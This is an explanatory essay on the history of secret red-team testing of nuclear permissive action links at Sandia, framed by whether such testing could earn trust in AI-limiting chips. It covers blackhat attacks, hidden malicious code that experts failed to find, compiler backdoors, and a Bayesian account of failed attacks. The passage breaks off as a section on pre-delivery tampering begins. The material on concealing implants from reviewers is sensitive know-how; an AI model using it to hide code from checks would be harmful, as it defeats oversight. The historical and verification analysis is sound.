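# Secret testing of nuclear use-control devices, and whether such testing could earn trust in AI enforcement hardware

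## Nuclear use control and the secrecy around its testing

Nuclear use control is the hardware and procedures that let a nuclear weapon detonate when the proper authority orders it, and prevent or delay detonation otherwise. In the United States that authority belongs to the President. The best-known piece of hardware is the permissive action link (PAL), a device in or on the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Since the early 1960s American weapons laboratories have tested such devices in secret, partly by paying their own experts to try to defeat them, a practice called adversary simulation. The public could neither examine the devices nor read the results. If the makers of chips that enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI) kept the workings secret, the public or a rival state would likewise have to rely on tests that somebody else ran.

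### Accidents, theft and unauthorized use

Weapons engineers distinguish use control from safety and physical security. Safety concerns accidents, such as fires, lightning strikes, aircraft crashes and technicians' mistakes. Physical security restricts access through guards, barriers, alarms and a rule that nobody works on a weapon alone. Use control matters when those protections have failed and an unauthorized person has the weapon and wants to detonate it. This distinction follows William Stevens, an engineer who spent three decades on the safety of American nuclear weapons. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) uses "S2C" for safety, security and control together.

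The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear weapons, gives numerical limits for safety. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in any single accident. Both limits apply to a weapon that has not yet received the signals that enable it. Use control has no such figure. Stevens defines it, in concept, as the probability that an adversary who has got past physical security can produce a nuclear detonation, but concedes that nobody can meaningfully quantify it because it depends entirely on the threat assumed. Unlike a fire, a thief with time, tools and some knowledge of electronics can look for the weak point in a circuit, and there is no body of data on past thefts from which to calculate a rate.

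The official definitions are also more modest than the word "lock" suggests. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, says use control serves to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. The current definition, in the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), similarly refers to "precluding or delaying" such use. So calling a device good enough may mean only that it would delay a certain kind of attacker for a certain time. The 2026 document, an order, also requires measures for recapturing stolen weapons, and a delay gives people time to recapture them.

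Every definition of use control also requires that the weapon work when the President orders its use. Insiders call the combined requirement the "always/never" rule. A PAL that jams in wartime is therefore a failure too, and the Department of Energy calls it "denial of authorized use" when someone deliberately causes that kind of failure. The two requirements favor different design choices, and so do safety and use control. A safety switch and a PAL can both be open switches in the circuit that arms the warhead. Stevens explains that the safety switch should close as late as practicable, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while the PAL should close as soon as practicable once a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. Sandia, his employer, therefore insisted on separate hardware for the two and put them in separate development organizations.

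"Surety" is the programme's umbrella term. In the Department of Energy's order, it covers safety, security and use control. Sandia's Surety Assessment Center, which dates from 1991, also included reliability. According to a footnote in the Pentagon's handbook, the nuclear community has never agreed on a definition.

### What the devices do

A PAL interrupts the path of a weapon's arming signal, and the correct code closes the gap. Some of the equipment, such as the box where the crew enters the code, may sit outside the weapon. Most modern American PALs contain a switch that accepts more than one code.

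Disablement features are for cases where keeping the weapon locked is not enough. With command disablement, a person triggers a mechanism that makes essential parts inoperable without an explosion. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. According to the Department of Defense, neither feature is on every weapon. In the early 1960s, the method was much cruder. If an enemy was about to capture a storage site, troops would fire explosive charges fastened to the weapons' casings or, as a last resort, burn the weapons.

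Some coded controls are not permissive action links (PALs). Crews of intercontinental missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need a code from outside before they can launch or prearm their weapons, but this control is part of the delivery system and need not be inside the warhead.

### The institutions

Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, design the nuclear explosive. A third, Sandia, turns those nuclear packages into weapons the military can deploy, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History Highlights Fact Sheet*. Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, the ordnance arm of Los Alamos, and opened a second site in Livermore in 1956, so "Livermore" in older documents can mean either organization. Sandia's work included most of a weapon's electrical system, where a PAL goes. Stevens recounts that Sandia nearly lost much of that work to the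 military in the early 1950s and kept it largely because its president, Donald Quarles, was persuasive.

All three laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that Congress created in 1946 to run the nuclear programme. The Energy Research and Development Administration replaced it in the mid-1970s, followed by the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration now oversees the laboratories. The armed services hold each weapon for most of its life and write the operational requirements. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, became involved because a coded switch posed the kind of problem its staff worked on, and it examined an early prototype.

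### From a NATO tour to NSAM 160

Early bombs needed no lock of this kind because their fissile core was a separate capsule. Agents of the Atomic Energy Commission held the capsule, and crews inserted it only in preparation for war. In 1957 "sealed-pit" weapons began to enter the stockpile. Their core was permanently inside the high explosive, so anyone who had one had a complete bomb. Early in 1960 the United States widened its deployments in Europe, including weapons meant for the aircraft and missiles of other NATO members. American custodians were to keep those weapons until a valid order released them to the allied unit.

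The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress, toured the European sites in December 1960 and came back doubting that American custody was real. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, was its scientific adviser on the trip. Earlier that year two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had given him a routine briefing on components for electrical safety, including an electromechanical switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented. Sandia wanted the switch for demolition charges. A missile warhead can carry a sensor that keeps it unarmed until it detects the acceleration of flight, but a charge that soldiers carry into place never goes through anything so distinctive. Wilkes's switch used an artificial signal instead, a series of electrical pulses sent from outside the weapon, which Stevens calls "a code, but not in a cryptographic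 sense". Agnew saw that this switch, designed to prevent accidents, could also address the committee's worry about custody, and it became the most famous use-control device.

It was not obvious to everyone that hardware was the answer. The White House had issued a memorandum on protecting NATO's weapons against unauthorized use by April 1961, as the *NSAM List* of President Kennedy's national security action memoranda records, and during that year and the following winter three committees under military or Pentagon chairmen studied the options in Top Secret reports. Some of the studies favoured no device at all, on the view that security measures were enough. The services also objected to the name. The device had been the "Prescribed Action Link", and they insisted on "Permissive", which Stevens reads as a sign of the struggle between civilian and military control. (An outside cryptographer,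 Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link".)

On May 1, 1962 officials told senior members of the Joint Committee that the President had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces, according to the record of the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). Four weeks later Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him a review of the locks. Kennedy attached it to his order of June 6, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), or NSAM 160. Wiesner listed four things a permissive link might be for, in rising order of technical difficulty, and was frank about how far the available equipment would go:

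- **Stopping a single psychotic individual.** Existing measures had already met this in part, and the new equipment would probably be decisive.
- **Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.** Wiesner left this outside the review.
- **Keeping control over American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat.** The equipment would "certainly deter" unauthorized use.
- **Making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it.** Engineers could not fully achieve this without new mechanisms to make the weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the link.

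Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The smallest covered little more than the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which would provide devices for all nuclear weapons already dispersed or due to go to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. It was expected to cost about $23 million, and installation was due to finish in August 1964. He also ordered urgent research into the "feasibility and desirability" of more advanced links. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows that the work had the highest national priority by March 1963.

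Wiesner wrote in his review that commanders at any level could hold the combination, and that the American custodial officer beside the weapon could hold it if circumstances required, which would leave the weapons as ready as they had been before. Giving that officer the combination would also leave them nearly as exposed to his bad judgment, however well the engineers had built the lock. Testing the hardware alone therefore cannot show how much protection a PAL provides, because that depends on who has the combination.

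The services accepted the devices without much enthusiasm. The batteries and chargers that powered early PAL equipment caused problems, and Stevens recalls that some officers long resented hardware that they thought civilians had forced on them and that might fail when a mission depended on it.

### Why outsiders had to take the locks on trust

This information is secret because an attacker could use a device's design to decide where to start, and could copy the method from a report of a successful test attack. The Department of Energy's current rules, in *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), put the two kinds of information in separate categories. "Sigma 15" covers the design and function of use-control systems, and "Sigma 14" covers the ways someone could detonate an American weapon without authority or stop it from working when ordered. Besides a security clearance,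 a reader needs authorization for the category and a need to know the specific item. An honest report on a weakness in a PAL comes close to the definition of Sigma 14, so outsiders may not see the document that would tell them most about the device.

Secrecy also extended to information that seems useless for defeating a PAL. *7,00 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (Unredacted, 2015) reported that a government committee still refused in 2015 to release the Cold War totals of American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, although it had just released the comparable figures for Navy surface ships. This habit of withholding makes it difficult for an outsider to tell which secrets are necessary and which are kept out of custom.

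The public, Congress and allied governments all had to trust the laboratories, but they had different access to information. The public had official assurances and the occasional remark. Bellovin quotes one designer's ambition that bypassing a PAL should be as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end", but this was a design goal rather than a test result. Congress was better placed because the Joint Committee could hear secrets and had itself raised the alarm, yet it depended on a man from one of the weapons laboratories for technical advice on its 1960 tour. Allied governments had these weapons on their soil, but Washington could hardly show them the details of the locks. Bellovin names allies among the people the locks were supposed to stop, and they were the original reason for having them.

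The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in American weapons not going off without orders. But a demonstration thorough enough to convince Soviet engineers that nobody could bypass the lock might also have taught them how to jam it. Even the American military services, which had access to the secret, had to take much of what the civilian designers told them on trust. Wiesner answered the concern that hurried installation would make weapons less reliable by writing that it was "now generally agreed" that it would not.

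### How far to rely on Stevens

Stevens's history is the fullest public account of how the laboratories tested these devices, but it has limits as a source. Sandia printed it in 2001 as an internal memorandum, and the public has a redacted copy. Stevens calls the style "personal, informal and candid", and according to a notice at the front, the statements are mostly his own. He first wrote for wide circulation within the weapons community, until reviewers told him that the detail called for a higher classification. He therefore produced two versions. The classified one includes "the outcomes of certain contentious but classified events", which the public version lacks and which readers would need to judge whether the tests worked.

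Stevens was also a safety specialist. He says he was not personally involved in the origin of PALs and relies on documents, conversations and a report by his colleague Gustavus Simmons. His pages on adversary simulation originated in a draft he wrote in 1981, while preparing to take over the division that did the work. His reliance on secondhand sources led to small errors. For example, he writes that NSAM 160 itself directed the laboratories to develop self-destruct mechanisms. In the declassified text, Wiesner recommends them in the attached review, and Kennedy asks more loosely for research.

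Stevens is also loyal to Sandia. He retired from it in 1985, wrote the history as its consultant, and believes that Quarles "literally saved" it. But he records plenty that reflects badly on Sandia, including safety specialists who felt that management had buried them in the organization and years when weapon designers underrated the danger of severe accidents. His testimony is probably good on who did what, how they organized the work and what they argued about, but much weaker on how strong any device turned out to be. The official orders and handbooks don't fill that gap, because they specify what officials must assess without reporting what the assessments found. Stevens advises readers with the right clearance to get the classified version.

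## How Sandia's engineers attacked their own locks

Sandia's engineers called the practice "blackhatting". The designer of a protective device was the "whitehat", and the colleague who tried to defeat it was the "blackhat". Stevens also uses the formal name "adversary simulation" and defines the practice as an organized effort to counter a designer's measures against particular kinds of tampering. The blackhat could use analysis, experiment or both. The only firm condition was that the designer could not be the blackhat, because Sandia wanted "a high degree of independence" in the assessment.

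The definition doesn't specify the conditions of the attack. An attacker might start with one sealed device or a full set of drawings, might have a week or a year, and might be allowed to ruin several devices while learning how they work. Different conditions represent different enemies. A soldier who seizes a bomb in a crisis has one weapon and little time, while a foreign laboratory might have studied stolen drawings for years. Stevens mentions no standard allowance of time, equipment and information, so saying that Sandia's experts attacked a lock could describe tests of very different severity.

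Sandia's engineers also attacked devices for different reasons. In design analysis, they looked for weaknesses that the designer could still remove or work around. In an effectiveness assessment, they judged how much protection the design gave. If a blackhat finds one way to defeat a switch, the design analysis has succeeded, because the designer knows what to change and nobody has to estimate how likely a real thief is to find the same method. An effectiveness assessor still has to work out what skill, equipment and time the method takes, and whether an easier one exists. Once the designer repairs the fault, the earlier assessment describes a device that Sandia no longer intends to build. Somebody has to attack the new version, and a blackhat who suggested the repair has a stake in its success.

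### Two weeks at the National Security Agency

The first case involved an electromechanical switch invented by Don Wilkes. Engineers in Wilkes's advanced components division, led by Bob Stromberg, recognized that the switch might reveal its code while operating. Stevens reports Stromberg's recollection that Sandia delivered prototype hardware to a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Washington, where the agency's staff tried for about two weeks to recover the code and failed.

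That did not satisfy John Kane, another member of Stromberg's division. After experiments that Stevens calls "highly imaginative", Kane devised a way to recover the code. His work was classified Top Secret, and he became one of Sandia's early blackhats. Wilkes, too, later became interested in countering more advanced protective systems and took part in attacks on them.

The episode went well as design analysis. Sandia already suspected a weakness, and Kane's persistence kept it from treating the failure of the government's codebreakers as proof that the suspicion was wrong. But the episode is hard to use as an effectiveness assessment, because the public account omits how long Kane worked, what equipment and drawings he had, and what Wilkes changed afterwards. These details would matter to anyone judging how a thief at a storage site in Germany would have fared against the same switch.

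### Building a lock without a specification

In mid-1963 use control became one of the main lines of Sandia's advanced development, meaning work on technology the military had not yet ordered. Sandia had people to spare because nuclear testing in the atmosphere was ending and Robert McNamara's Pentagon was cancelling or stretching out weapon projects. Stevens estimates that advanced development grew from 10 or 15 percent of Sandia's research and development to more than 40 percent in the years 1963 to 1968.

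The engineers now had to combine the lock with the self-destruct mechanisms that Wiesner had recommended, which was harder than building another coded switch. Sandia called the combination a permissive arming and protection system, or PAPS. The nuclear design laboratory at Livermore did the early work, and in 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved the work to Sandia's main site in Albuquerque.

Use control had no "performance specification" of the kind that guided ordinary weapons work. Stevens writes that nobody had defined either the threats or the appropriate responses to them. For ordinary weapons work, a committee had set a reliability goal in the early 1950s of no more than one failure in a hundred uses. To protect the bomber's crew, engineers also aimed for no more than one premature detonation in a thousand releases. These figures were hard to confirm, and the committee acknowledged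 that nobody could verify a weapon's reliability short of using it in war, but they gave designers a target and testers a standard for measuring parts.

Writing out the missing number shows the difficulty. By the ordinary rules of probability, an engineer would have to add up the risk over every kind of adversary who might get the weapon:

P(detonation, given a lost weapon) = the sum, over all adversaries, of P(this adversary has it) × P(this adversary succeeds)

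Nobody could estimate who would take a weapon, and the chance of success depends partly on whether there is a workable method the defenders have not thought of. An attack experiment gives information about that chance only for the kind of adversary the blackhats imitate. Sandia could therefore run such experiments for years without learning the overall probability.

Without a specification, a blackhat also had no agreed threshold at which to declare that a lock had passed and stop testing. In safety work, as Stevens explains, a design either reached the agreed threshold or did not. Designs that reached it earned no extra credit for being "safer" and competed on cost, size and weight.

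Sandia responded by setting up a "Counter-Effort" division. Kane and an electronics specialist joined it temporarily as tutors, and according to Stevens, attacks on the PAPS systems became an institution under Gustavus Simmons. The division could partly make up for the missing specification, since the designers could at least try to withstand whatever attacks its members thought of. But this standard was only as demanding as those attacks, and an outsider would have had to know who the attackers were and what they had tried in order to judge it.

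Sources differ about Simmons's part. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*, a profile based on a conversation with him at 93, credits his group with developing the first PAL. Stevens credits Wilkes with that switch and says Simmons led engineers who attacked the locks. The dates support Stevens. Wilkes's switch existed early in 1960, before Kennedy took office, while the profile says Simmons returned to Sandia to lead a group that President Kennedy had mandated. Simmons may well have contributed to later PALs, and after sixty years people could easily confuse building the locks with attacking them, especially since some of the same engineers did both.

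### Rival switches and hired attackers

Some Sandia engineers wanted the PAL switch that would follow Wilkes's to be another electromechanical device, with moving parts, and others wanted an electronic one. Stevens recalls keen competition between the two groups. Kane continued to attack the electromechanical designs, and Sandia appointed Chuck Gross, an electronics specialist who supervised a division, to attack the electronic ones. Each blackhat therefore knew the technology he was attacking.

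The rivalry probably helped, because advocates of one kind of switch had reason to want faults in the other kind found and reported. That would have made it harder for a department to keep quiet about its own design's defects. But Gross was attacking a switch designed by colleagues in his own department, radar development, where, according to Stevens, Sandia's blackhatting had begun as a form of "loyal opposition". An attacker in that position wanted his department's product to succeed and was supposed to help by finding its faults before anyone else did.

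As the work grew, Del Olson's division, which had been responsible for the safety of weapon systems, switched entirely to PALs and PAPS. One section, under Max Newsom, designed protective components. Another, under Gene Ives, handled the systems as a whole, and two of its members arranged for people to attack both candidate technologies. Olson was therefore responsible both for the designs and for arranging the attacks on them. As Stevens describes the arrangement, no separate chain of command within Sandia would have prevented Olson from softening an awkward result if he had wanted to.

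Stevens writes that Sandia's staff at the time specialized to an extreme degree in nuclear weapons. To avoid the pitfalls of such narrow expertise, Sandia hired the Stanford Research Institute in California and a young local firm, Braddock, Dunn and McDonald, under contracts running from July 1963 to November 1965. These contractors could bring ways of thinking that weapons engineers lacked, and they had more than two years, far longer than the NSA's two weeks. But Sandia was their customer, and they could not publish what they found. Stevens does not report their results.

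The contracts therefore gave Sandia a fresh look at its designs but gave the public nothing it could check. Sandia could fix any design the contractors defeated. If they failed to defeat one, an outsider could not judge the result without knowing what Sandia had given them and what they had tried.

### Does the attacker need to be independent?

Kane succeeded even though he and Wilkes worked in the same division, so Stevens finds it difficult to argue that independence is essential to effective and credible adversary simulation. He suggests that deep immersion in the relevant technology, in this case small electromechanical switches, may matter more. In his view, assessments of safety, security and use control in general require committed management, some independence for the assessors and, most importantly, assessors who are deeply immersed in the relevant science and engineering and in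 methods of assessment.

This is a plausible account of how people find faults. The NSA's staff knew codes, but the code was inside a machine, and Kane's division developed such machines. Someone who works with a technology every day is likely to notice when it behaves oddly and to know which oddities are worth pursuing.

The evidence is thin, though, because Stevens is comparing one success with one failure, and the two attempts differed in more than the attackers' independence. The NSA's staff had about two weeks, while Stevens records no deadline for Kane, who could presumably ask Wilkes how the switch worked. Kane's success may have come from more time, better access, or stubbornness. There is also a selection problem, since Stevens would have had no story to tell if another insider had missed a fault or had decided not to press the matter against a colleague.

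Kane also met Sandia's definition of independence, since he had not designed the switch. But he was not independent of the designer's organization. That kind of independence matters more after a tester finds a fault than during the search, because he then has to report it and his managers have to decide whether to delay the project.

In 1967, Bob Reed represented Sandia on the group studying the safety of Project Gasbuggy, a plan to release natural gas in New Mexico with an underground nuclear explosion. Livermore proposed to remove a mechanical safety measure from the explosive before lowering it into the hole. Reed objected and won, and the organizers postponed the test to make changes. Stevens recounts that Livermore's test director then attacked Reed personally and asked Jack Howard, a senior manager at Sandia, to take him off the safety study groups, but Howard did not. Reed could hold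 his position partly because the test director was not his boss.

Another critic, Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore site, had less protection. That year he wrote a paper titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out that Sandia assigned far more people to assessing whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Stevens, whom Sandia asked to review the paper, thought it overlooked Sandia's achievements and would attract the attention of its adversaries and competitors. Sandia recalled the paper and put a single copy in a permanent file. The paper still started considerable debate inside Sandia. Managers apparently considered their response proper, although Stevens admits that someone could later accuse them of suppressing dissent.

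Both disputes concerned safety, but a blackhat who found a weakness in a PAL would have faced the same pressures, and stricter secrecy would have made it harder to report the weakness elsewhere. Sandia had recognized the general problem by 1951, when it put its reliability assessors in a single organization with some independence from the designers.

Immersion is also limited by secrecy, because an engineer cannot draw on knowledge that another agency keeps secret. Bellovin describes an exchange at a colloquium for Simmons's retirement. Simmons said he had learned about public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, from a column in *Scientific American*. Five minutes later Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the NSA, said that the agency had invented it in the 1960s because of NSAM 160, Kennedy's order on the locks. Simmons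 agreed. Bellovin looked for documents to confirm Frazer's claim but found nothing conclusive. If Frazer was right, Simmons, who had run Sandia's attacks on coded locks, learned of a major advance in cryptography from a magazine, years after the NSA had made it while working on the same problem.

So Stevens has a good argument for putting someone like Kane on the team, but a weak one for doing without independence. That second argument is even weaker for people outside the laboratory. Stromberg could judge Kane's evidence himself, but an outsider had only the laboratory's word, and how much that was worth depended on what the laboratory reported. Kane embarrassed his own division when he reported that he had recovered the code, which is a reason to believe him. If he had reported finding nothing wrong, an outsider would have had to wonder how hard he had tried and whether anybody had pressured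 him.

### After the projects ended

The advanced development projects were complete in 1965, but no customer wanted the technology yet. Sandia shelved it and broke up the team of whitehats. The attackers' division survived for a time because, Stevens writes, Simmons and his staff turned to uses of the technology outside weapons.

Much of Sandia's most organized attack work was therefore on systems that the military did not immediately adopt. Weapons in the field often had much simpler controls. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and in 1981 half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks. An allied official who heard in the late 1960s that Sandia had paid experts to attack its use-control designs would have been wrong to assume that the weapons in his country contained those designs.

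The people involved were a small, connected group. Wilkes, a lock designer, also invented the rolamite, a switch that Sandia National Laboratories says was originally meant to detect a warhead's acceleration and later triggered car airbags. Simmons, who had run the attacks on locks, left Sandia in 1969 to help found Rolamite, Inc., and returned after a hostile takeover, according to Sandia Lab News. An outside reviewer would have wanted to know about such ties, though nothing in this history suggests that Simmons had gone easy on Wilkes's designs.

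Blackhatting continued. A staffing chart in Stevens's history covers Sandia's specialists in use control and adversary simulation until 1981 and shows several experiments that included players from different organizations. By 1985 Sandia was also staffing adversary simulation studies for computer software.

Some of the later work was mathematical. Sandia National Laboratories lists the 1984 factoring of a 69-digit number as part of a continuing "black hat" effort to test weapon security codes. Factoring means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give a large one, and some public-key codes are secure only as long as nobody can factor the number they use. Sandia had a practical interest in such codes. Bellovin reports that engineers built a prototype PAL with public-key cryptography in the late 1980s, although the military never deployed it.

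Outsiders can trust this kind of attack much more easily than Kane's. Anybody can check the answer by multiplying the factors together, and the answer reveals nothing about a weapon's wiring. It also gives a rough measure of strength by showing that a number of that size is too small to protect a code. But the attack tests only the mathematics, so outsiders could check only the part of the work that depended least on the weapon. A PAL could use a code that no mathematician can break and still have a fault in the switch.

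### The codes and the people who held them

Stevens states that the simulations by Sandia's use-control blackhats covered "only the protective hardware, not the code management and other administrative procedures". A blackhat could spend a year on a switch without asking who had chosen the code, who kept a copy, or how the code would reach the unit that needed it. The reason may simply be that Sandia designed the hardware while the armed services held the weapons.

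It leaves a large gap because, as Wiesner's review acknowledged, the officer guarding a weapon might hold its combination. Bellovin, who worked from public sources and never had a clearance, reports that strategic missiles in the United States had coded controls by 1974, but that the launch code was eight zeros. An expert could have examined the equipment on such a missile and truthfully reported that he knew of no way to get past it without the code.

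Codes can also be misplaced. Bellovin recounts that President Carter's authorization codes were sent to the cleaners, and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. These codes authorize an order and do not unlock a PAL. But the lock is meant to enforce the President's decision, and it cannot do so reliably if the people handling the order do not know whether it is genuine.

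Even a perfect PAL can't prevent a weapon's use once a crew has properly unlocked it. Simmons told Sandia Lab News that the purpose of the 1960s effort was to separate possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. After he became Sandia's first Senior Fellow in 1986, he looked for a way to restore that separation during a war, so that a president could regain control of weapons that crews had unlocked but not fired. He made some progress on codes that would release some weapons but not others, but he found no effective way to lock a weapon again.

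Simmons also wrote a history of how the government managed PAL codes in the early years. In his bibliography, Stevens lists it as a classified draft from March 1978 and his own 53-page review of blackhatting as unclassified.

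## What a failed attack proves, and the hidden-code experiments

When Sandia's attackers defeated a lock, they could demonstrate the fault, but a failed attack meant either that the lock was sound or that they had missed something. A laboratory repairs the faults its attackers find, so it can mostly offer a doubtful outsider only a list of failed attacks. How much that list proves can partly be calculated.

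Suppose that before any testing there is a probability p that a device has a flaw of the kind the testers are looking for. If the flaw exists, each team has a chance d of finding it. Now n teams work independently, and all of them find nothing. The probability that the flaw exists and every team missed it is p(1 − d)^n, and the probability that there was no flaw to find is 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of a missed flaw by the sum of the two:

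P(flaw, after n failures) = p(1 − d)^n / [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

Say p is 0.2 and three teams have failed. If each team had an even chance of finding the flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight, and the probability of a flaw falls from 20 percent to 0.025/0.825, or about 3 percent. If each team had only a one in ten chance, all three would miss it 73 percent of the time, and the probability falls only to about 15 percent. The public announcement that three expert teams tried and failed would be the same in both cases.

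The formula also assumes the teams are independent. Suppose d is 0.5, but the three teams trained together and use the same equipment, so if one misses the flaw, they all do. They then count as a single team, and the probability is about 11 percent.

Sabotage software called Fast16 exploited this kind of false independence. Researchers at the security firm Symantec confirmed that it was designed to corrupt computer simulations of nuclear explosions, probably in Iran (Zetter, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*). It also spread to other computers on the same network. An engineer who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another machine would get the same wrong answer, a researcher explained in a public radio report (BTPM, 2026).

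Near-certainty that there is no flaw requires many failed attacks. If the initial probability of a flaw is 20 percent and each team has an even chance of finding one that exists, 18 independent teams would have to fail to bring that probability down to one in a million. With d at 0.1, 118 would have to fail. It is hard to imagine any laboratory finding even 18 teams that think differently enough to count as independent.

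Outsiders know neither d nor how much the teams overlap. d depends on the conditions of the attacks, which Stevens's public account mostly omits. Sandia's engineers were right to keep suspecting their first coded switch after the National Security Agency (NSA) failed to beat it in two weeks. If d is 0.1, a single failed attack lowers a 20 percent probability of a flaw only to 18 percent. Outsiders may not know n either, because a laboratory can report three failed attacks and leave out a fourth that succeeded. It may do so in good faith, having since repaired the flaw.

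Even the laboratory knows d only roughly. The direct way to measure it is to plant a flaw and see who finds it, as Sandia did with software in the 1980s.

### Gosler's hidden routines

In mid-1983 four people at Sandia began a two-year study of whether a hostile programmer could corrupt software so that it bypassed the protection it was supposed to provide. Dick Smith, who led the division responsible for the study, worked in Stevens's department, so Stevens was much closer to these events than to the origin of permissive action links (PALs). Stevens recalls that the team, principally James Gosler, consistently "cracked" security codes then in military and commercial use, especially copy protection.

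Gosler then wrote a program, announced that it contained a malicious routine, and gave it to adversary simulation teams, who failed to find the routine. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia vice president, arranged for Gosler to brief the laboratory's senior managers, and Gosler triggered the routine during the briefing.

*James Gosler* (2026), an official biography from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, records that Gosler joined Sandia in 1979 and developed ways to attack cryptographic and nuclear weapon systems. About thirty years after the experiments, he told a journalist much more about them. He dated them to 1985 and called the study Chaperon. Sandia divided its specialists into subverters, who planted something harmful in a security program, and evaluators, who looked for it.

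Gosler hid two implants in the program. One used a few lines from the computer game Zork to make the program reveal values it should have kept secret, and he expected his colleagues to spot it quickly. He has never described the other in public. The evaluators searched for months, found neither, and finally demanded that he tell them what he had done. His explanation took three eight-hour briefings.

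In a second round, Chaperon 2, someone else hid the implant. About a hundred Sandia engineers searched for it for weeks or months. Some came close, but Gosler was the only one who found it.

Word of this reached the NSA. In 1987 Gosler asked Robert Morris Sr., chief scientist at the agency's computer security center, how complex a program could be before nobody could know everything it might do. Morris guessed that he would have complete confidence in a program of 10,000 lines or fewer and none in one of more than 100,000. Gosler showed him a program of fewer than 3,000 lines that contained the harder of his two implants. Morris brought in a group of the NSA's mathematicians and engineers. None found the implant, and none could reproduce it even after Gosler had shown them where it was. In 1989 the agency made Gosler its first visiting scientist from Sandia.

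Stevens does not use the name Chaperon, and he mentions one program while Gosler describes two implants, but they are probably describing the same work. Both say that skilled people searched for something they knew was there and did not find it. The program's size and the length of the search come from recollections, chiefly Gosler's, and he had no reason to understate the puzzle's difficulty. Outsiders can check the general claim that hidden code can escape skilled reviewers against public evidence. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020) describes open competitions in which programmers wrote malicious code that passed visual inspection.

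Everyone in the Sandia experiment knew that the routine existed, so p was 1 and no number of failed searches could lower it. The experiment measured d, which was very low. It would probably be even lower in ordinary work, where reviewers do not know that there is anything to find and stop when their scheduled time runs out. On the other hand, Gosler was unusually good at hiding code and could change the code freely. A foreign agency would first have to get access to the program, which makes a planted flaw less likely to exist but no easier to find.

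It is hard to estimate d from Chaperon 2. One engineer in a hundred found the implant, which suggests a chance of about 1 percent for each, but that engineer was Gosler, the laboratory's best-known specialist in hiding such things. A search without him might have had a very different chance of success. An outsider who read that "a hundred experts" had examined a device would not know whether they included someone with his skills.

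Flaws that nobody can find also limit how far failed attacks can lower the probability of a flaw. If p is 0.2 and one flaw in five is so well hidden that every team will miss it, then even an unlimited number of failed attacks by teams of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 0.04/0.84, or about 5 percent.

### Whether software could do a lock's job

The managers had been considering whether Sandia could rely on software, with very high confidence, to prevent accidental detonation or unauthorized use. Stevens writes that after Gosler's demonstration, that question "seemed moot". He does not mention a formal decision.

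The conclusion follows as a judgment about inspection. The reason to trust a program would have been that experts had gone through it and found nothing wrong. Gosler produced a program that was badly wrong even though experts had gone through it. One such example is enough to refute a claim of near-certainty, and nuclear weapons work required near-certainty.

It is less clear that the experiment favored hardware. Stevens mentions no comparable trial in which someone planted a defect in a switch for colleagues to find, and the NSA's staff had already missed a fault in a switch. The better argument for hardware is simplicity. An engineer can test a mechanical switch in every position, while even a short program can behave in more ways than anyone could test. That argument would not apply to a complicated chip.

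According to the published accounts of the experiment, the evaluators read and probed the program, but nobody tried to prove mathematically that it did only what its specification allowed. Outsiders could check such a proof without trusting its author. The Nautilus Institute's *Security at Extreme Scales*, a paper on nuclear command systems, argues for wider use of these proofs and for systems many orders of magnitude smaller, so that skeptics can verify the systems' security for themselves.

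But the proof would cover only the program as written. Gosler had heard a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, about compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the text. Neither reading the text nor proving something about it would reveal such a back door, or a fault in the chip that runs the program.

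Newer nuclear weapons nevertheless depend on software, whereas older designs mostly used analog signals and mechanical switches, according to Epifanovskaya's *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear* (2022). Epifanovskaya considers standard software testing inadequate for the newer weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the control unit inside the B61-12 bomb as an example of the digital systems now in the stockpile. Weapons due to enter service after 2030 may contain more such systems. GAO does not say whether any use-control feature in these weapons depends on software.

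### Tampering before delivery

Gosler worked inside the laboratory and could alter the program as he liked. A foreign adversary would have to interfere at some point between design and delivery, as Soviet intelligence had done.

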